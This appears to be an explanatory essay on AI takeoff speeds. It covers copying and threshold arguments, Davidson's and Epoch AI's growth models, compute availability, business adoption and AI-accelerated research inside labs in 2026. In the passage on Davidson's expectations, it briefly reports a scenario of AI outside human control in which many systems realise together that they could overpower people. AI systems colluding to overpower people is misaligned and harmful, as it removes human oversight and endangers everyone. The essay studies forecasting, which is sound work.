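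Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 AI researchers. They produce 100,000 researcher-seconds of thought every second, so the models match their combined output once a token is worth 1/230 of a researcher-second. Models that weak could contribute by working through many more steps than a skilled person needs, splitting a problem into small parts, or generating a huge number of possible solutions and picking the best. AI would then transform research well before any single copy matched an expert, and n₀ × q₀ would already be very large by the time one did.

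Finnveden noted in a footnote that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people might do most AI research until the models finally "get it", and the models would then take over by a huge margin. He also thought AI might automate one task at a time, using specialised systems rather than ones that are mediocre at everything.

A commenter offered weak evidence that quantity helps. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems, a leading system used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix. At the rate of human thought that Denain and colleagues assumed, that is about eleven working days. Software suits this approach because a program can often check whether a fix works. Producing a thousand answers is much less useful when nobody can easily tell a good one from a bad one. In fields that depend on such judgments, people could still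 be doing the work until a better model arrived.

### Adding a threshold to the argument

AI Impacts suspected it had missed a stronger version of "train vs. test". That version might combine copying with a threshold in value. No employer wants a model that does a job slightly worse than a human worker, but every employer might want the next model if it is slightly better, and its developer can supply a million copies. A small technical improvement would then raise q from almost nothing to a worker's full output, and copying would multiply the result.

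Transatlantic flight produced a jump of this kind. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, so their speed did not affect the record for crossing it. Once their range passed about 1,600 miles, many years of improvement in speed counted at once. The first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record speed for carrying a military payload across the ocean jumped by about 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Copying could have a similar effect in AI. Developers can run more copies every year, but on a job that needs human-level judgment throughout, the extra copies don't help until a model is good enough to do the job.

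AI Impacts argued on economic grounds that a threshold in usefulness need not cause a jump in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would barely change. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they brought a huge jump in power per weight but no clear gain in cost-effectiveness.

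The reply is less convincing for software. The gun's higher price comes from the cost of making each one, but an AI developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of copies. If competition pushed prices towards the cost of running the model, users could get a large jump in value for money even though training had been very expensive. The reply also holds only if manufacturers foresee the threshold. But inference scaling makes AI more like the gun. A developer may first pass a threshold by using 100 times as much computation on each task, so the first copies good enough to pass it would also be expensive to run.

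AI Impacts also doubted that "human level" is a single threshold, because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage or disadvantage varies from task to task. Machines can usually help people before they can replace them, as navigation software helps drivers. AI Impacts conceded that not every ability can help people in this way. For example, a computer that thinks very fast but can't drive safely can't make a human driver think faster.

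How much that concession matters depends on how closely the thresholds bunch together. Suppose the economy has 1,000 equally valuable kinds of work. If AI becomes good enough at them one at a time over ten years, each threshold affects a tenth of a percent of the total, and the curve is nearly smooth however many copies are available. If one new model becomes good enough at 500 of them, cheap copies can suddenly do half of all work. That could happen if most jobs depended on the same missing ability, such as noticing and correcting one's own mistakes over weeks of work. AI Impacts said it would reconsider if human abilities turned out to lie in a very narrow range on some dimension of thinking that matters almost everywhere.

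## How fast would the effects of a new system spread?

Even if cheap copying can't make AI's impact jump above its trend, the effects of AGI could still arrive very quickly. A measure of impact that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year while staying on trend.

### Two ways to time a takeoff

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth, output doubles about every 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff is more than six times as fast as ordinary growth. But people would get several years of obviously abnormal growth as a warning, whereas in a fast takeoff output would double within a year without that warning.

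The test measures effects, so it would miss an undeployed AI system that could do half of all work. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 draft report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore separated capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows, which also depends on deployment decisions and bottlenecks.

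Davidson defined capabilities takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to when it could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, a 50% chance that it would take less than three years and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. Even if AI progress had no sudden kinks, he put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at about 15%.

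Davidson measured both the size of the gap and the speed of crossing it in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that training AI to do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. He expected the effective compute in training runs to grow more than fivefold a year while AI crossed this gap, and possibly 100-fold, as investors spent more and AI did more of the research. A 10,000-fold increase takes nearly six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

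For takeoff to last less than a year, the gap must also be smaller. Davidson thought it might be smaller because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Making a language model three times larger, with training data to match, takes about ten times as much computation. At 100-fold annual growth, developers would cross a tenfold gap in six months, along a smooth curve.

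Davidson said these probabilities were still in flux and not robust. They also depend on his 2023 guess that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁶ operations. With a guess of 10³¹, his estimated chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose to about 40%. At the time, he doubted that AI could readily do even 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks.

### Why copying makes growth accelerate

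Epoch AI has modelled how the ability to "train once, deploy many" affects growth. A developer may use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but each running copy needs only a few dozen, and every copy benefits from the training. Extra chips can therefore increase both the number of copies and the quality of all of them.

Let T be the computation spent on training, I the computation spent on inference, and f(T, I) the resulting output. Epoch AI assumed that:

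- Running twice as many copies of a model doubles output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference.
- A developer can cut training by a factor of x and make up for it with xᶜ times as much inference, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ).

Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first equation, this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Since g(1) is a constant:

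output ∝ I × Tᶜ

The exponent c measures how much extra training reduces the inference needed. If c is 1, ten times as much training cuts inference by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's earlier work suggested a value around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A developer that doubles its chips can double both T and I, which raises output by a factor of 2 × 2ᶜ. That is 4 if c is 1, and about 2.8 if c is 0.5.

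Epoch AI then imagined an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them to run and train more AI. More chips mean more copies and better training, which speed up chip production, so the growth rate keeps rising. If c is 1, Epoch AI's equations imply that output eventually grows in proportion to 1/τ³, where τ is the time left before the equations give infinite output. Each doubling then takes about 21% less time than the one before. A four-year doubling would be followed by doublings of 3.2, 2.5, 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0 years. Over these seven doublings, output would grow 128-fold in under 16 years without a sudden jump, which is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

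The model's growth is smooth partly because of its assumptions. Training computation accumulates continuously in the model, so there is no moment when a training run ends and a new system starts work. Output also rises smoothly with training, which rules out a threshold below which an AI system is useless. The model therefore shows that copying can speed up growth without a jump, but not that jumps won't happen.

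The model has other limits. Developers can trade training against inference only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI showed that returns still increase if the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed bounds, but at some point more training stops improving performance on a given task. The model also assumes that chips never wear out, that the economy reinvests everything it produces, and that a large increase in AI output doesn't lower its price.

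### Is there spare hardware?

In Epoch AI's imagined economy, growth has to wait for new chips. The deployment-scaling argument predicts something more sudden because it assumes that enough chips already exist. People often call this a "compute overhang", but the term has no agreed meaning. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short online post, and the comments below it contain several:

- The world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The post dismisses this as useless, because with good enough methods very little hardware would do.
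- Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. The post prefers this definition.
- Before AGI, somebody may discover a sufficient algorithm while training runs are still well below the largest attainable size.
- After AGI, a better design might get far more intelligence out of the same amount of computation.
- Building an advanced system takes much more computation than running it.

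The "train vs. test" argument relies on the difference between building a system and running it. A developer could have this kind of overhang even if it couldn't enlarge its training runs, because it could run copies on the chips it already had. But those chips may already be in use.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest likely ran smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

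Little of this hardware seems to be idle. In a May 2026 analysis published by Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla compared the 3.4-fold annual growth in the world's capacity to run a fixed model with signs that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about 18 months.

The demand figure is less reliable than the supply figure. It comes partly from counts of tokens that Google and other providers had already processed, so the available chips met that demand. Some of the growth probably came from smaller models, but Emberson and Sevilla didn't know how much. Prices are better evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May 2026, and Anthropic had agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

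Supply has since grown faster than the May estimate, at least for some work. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks using software tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agentic measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter more in long tasks. Even so, 4.6-fold is less than half the estimated growth in demand.

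When chips are scarce, copies of a new system have to displace work that somebody already values. AI Impacts' replacement objection then applies to every chip in use, whether or not it was running the previous model.

Even when chips are scarce, their use can change quickly. The owner of a much better system could take chips from less valuable work or outbid other customers for them. OpenAI's experience suggests how quickly chips can move. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59% among the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. These chips moved away from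 a new model, but the same flexibility would help a company move chips towards one.

The total stock of computing power still limits how many copies of a system can run. A developer with 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power could multiply its copies by at most seven to ten, even if it obtained all the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI may also acquire most of the world's AI computing power before AGI arrives, which would leave them less room for a sudden increase. Epoch AI calculated that if the two companies started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than it, they would have about 80% within five years. Taking over every remaining chip would then increase their number of copies by only a quarter.

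### Adoption by businesses and workers

Customers also have to find uses for the copies. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

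These figures could mean that firms are slow to adopt useful systems, or that the systems still can't do much of the work. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An AGI would not have that weakness, so present adoption rates may greatly underestimate how quickly businesses would use one.

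Companies take time to benefit from current AI because they have to adapt it to each job and change the way they work. A very powerful AI could do much of the adapting itself and spread quickly. If the deployment lag suddenly disappeared, AI's impact could jump. Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that systems of intermediate ability would take an intermediate time to deploy, so the lag would shrink gradually.

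Yudkowsky's point about regulation and bureaucracy also applies here, because more capable AI doesn't automatically remove these obstacles. A hospital may need a regulator's permission to use an AI doctor, no matter how good the AI is. If Yudkowsky is right, the economy could change little while AI becomes far more capable, and then change abruptly once a system can act without waiting for institutions to adopt it.

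Davidson's expectations fell between these views. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AI remained under human control, he thought deployment would take around ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because workers would resist and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. But he also thought companies could cause a delayed jump by keeping their best systems for their own research, where the systems could help build better ones, and offering them to the public only after progress had slowed. AI outside human control could have an even more sudden impact if many systems realised at once that together they could overpower people.

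### Deployment inside AI companies

A developer using its own model for research doesn't need customers and can immediately give the model access to its code and chips. Davidson therefore expected AI's impact on AI research to follow AI's abilities closely.

OpenAI's figures show copies taking on a large amount of work within months. Before June 2026, its research agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time doesn't measure useful output, though. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up less than these figures suggest.

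OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents working unaided completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing code to run and serve models. Such code affects how many copies of a model a company can run on its chips, so people are still needed for part of the scaling described in the argument as almost effortless.

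Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of Google DeepMind's research from start to finish. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

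At Anthropic, outside evaluators found a larger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data but had to leave out most of its best evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At the low end, the effect at Anthropic would be similar to the effect at DeepMind. Even a true doubling would mean two years of progress in one year, an excess of one year by AI Impacts' formula.

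Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would still take about ten times as much research labour. AI improves through both better algorithms and more training computation, so to double the overall pace through better algorithms alone, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour when the number of chips stays the same. This implies four to nine times as much labour, and she raised the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

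The same square root lowers the estimated effect of a sudden supply of copies. In the earlier example, 230,000 copies raised a research field's output 3.3-fold, equal to about 24 years of progress, assuming output is proportional to labour. With Cotra's square root, output rises only 1.8-fold, equal to about 12 years, which is still a substantial discontinuity. The gain could be even smaller because the copies would use chips that could have run experiments. Cotra also compared a tenfold increase in labour to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, rather than to having ten people for every one, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

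Cotra thought the acceleration could compound, with faster research producing better AI researchers, and that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the opposite conclusion from the companies' data. At an 80% success rate, benchmark trends implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as those it actually completed inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up in messier research could be smaller than METR found.

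Anthropic has begun an experiment relevant to how fast a new model takes effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Such a wait makes sense only if researchers would otherwise start using the model sooner. If a new model made research 20% faster, Anthropic would lose about three days of work at the old pace by waiting. If the model made research ten times faster, it would lose about four months.

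People still set priorities and judge results at these companies, which limits how much current agents can speed up research. An AGI could do those jobs too, so a company's past experience may be a poor guide to how fast its research would go afterwards, though experiments would still need chips. An AGI used only by its developer could speed up AI research for months before it had much effect on world output.
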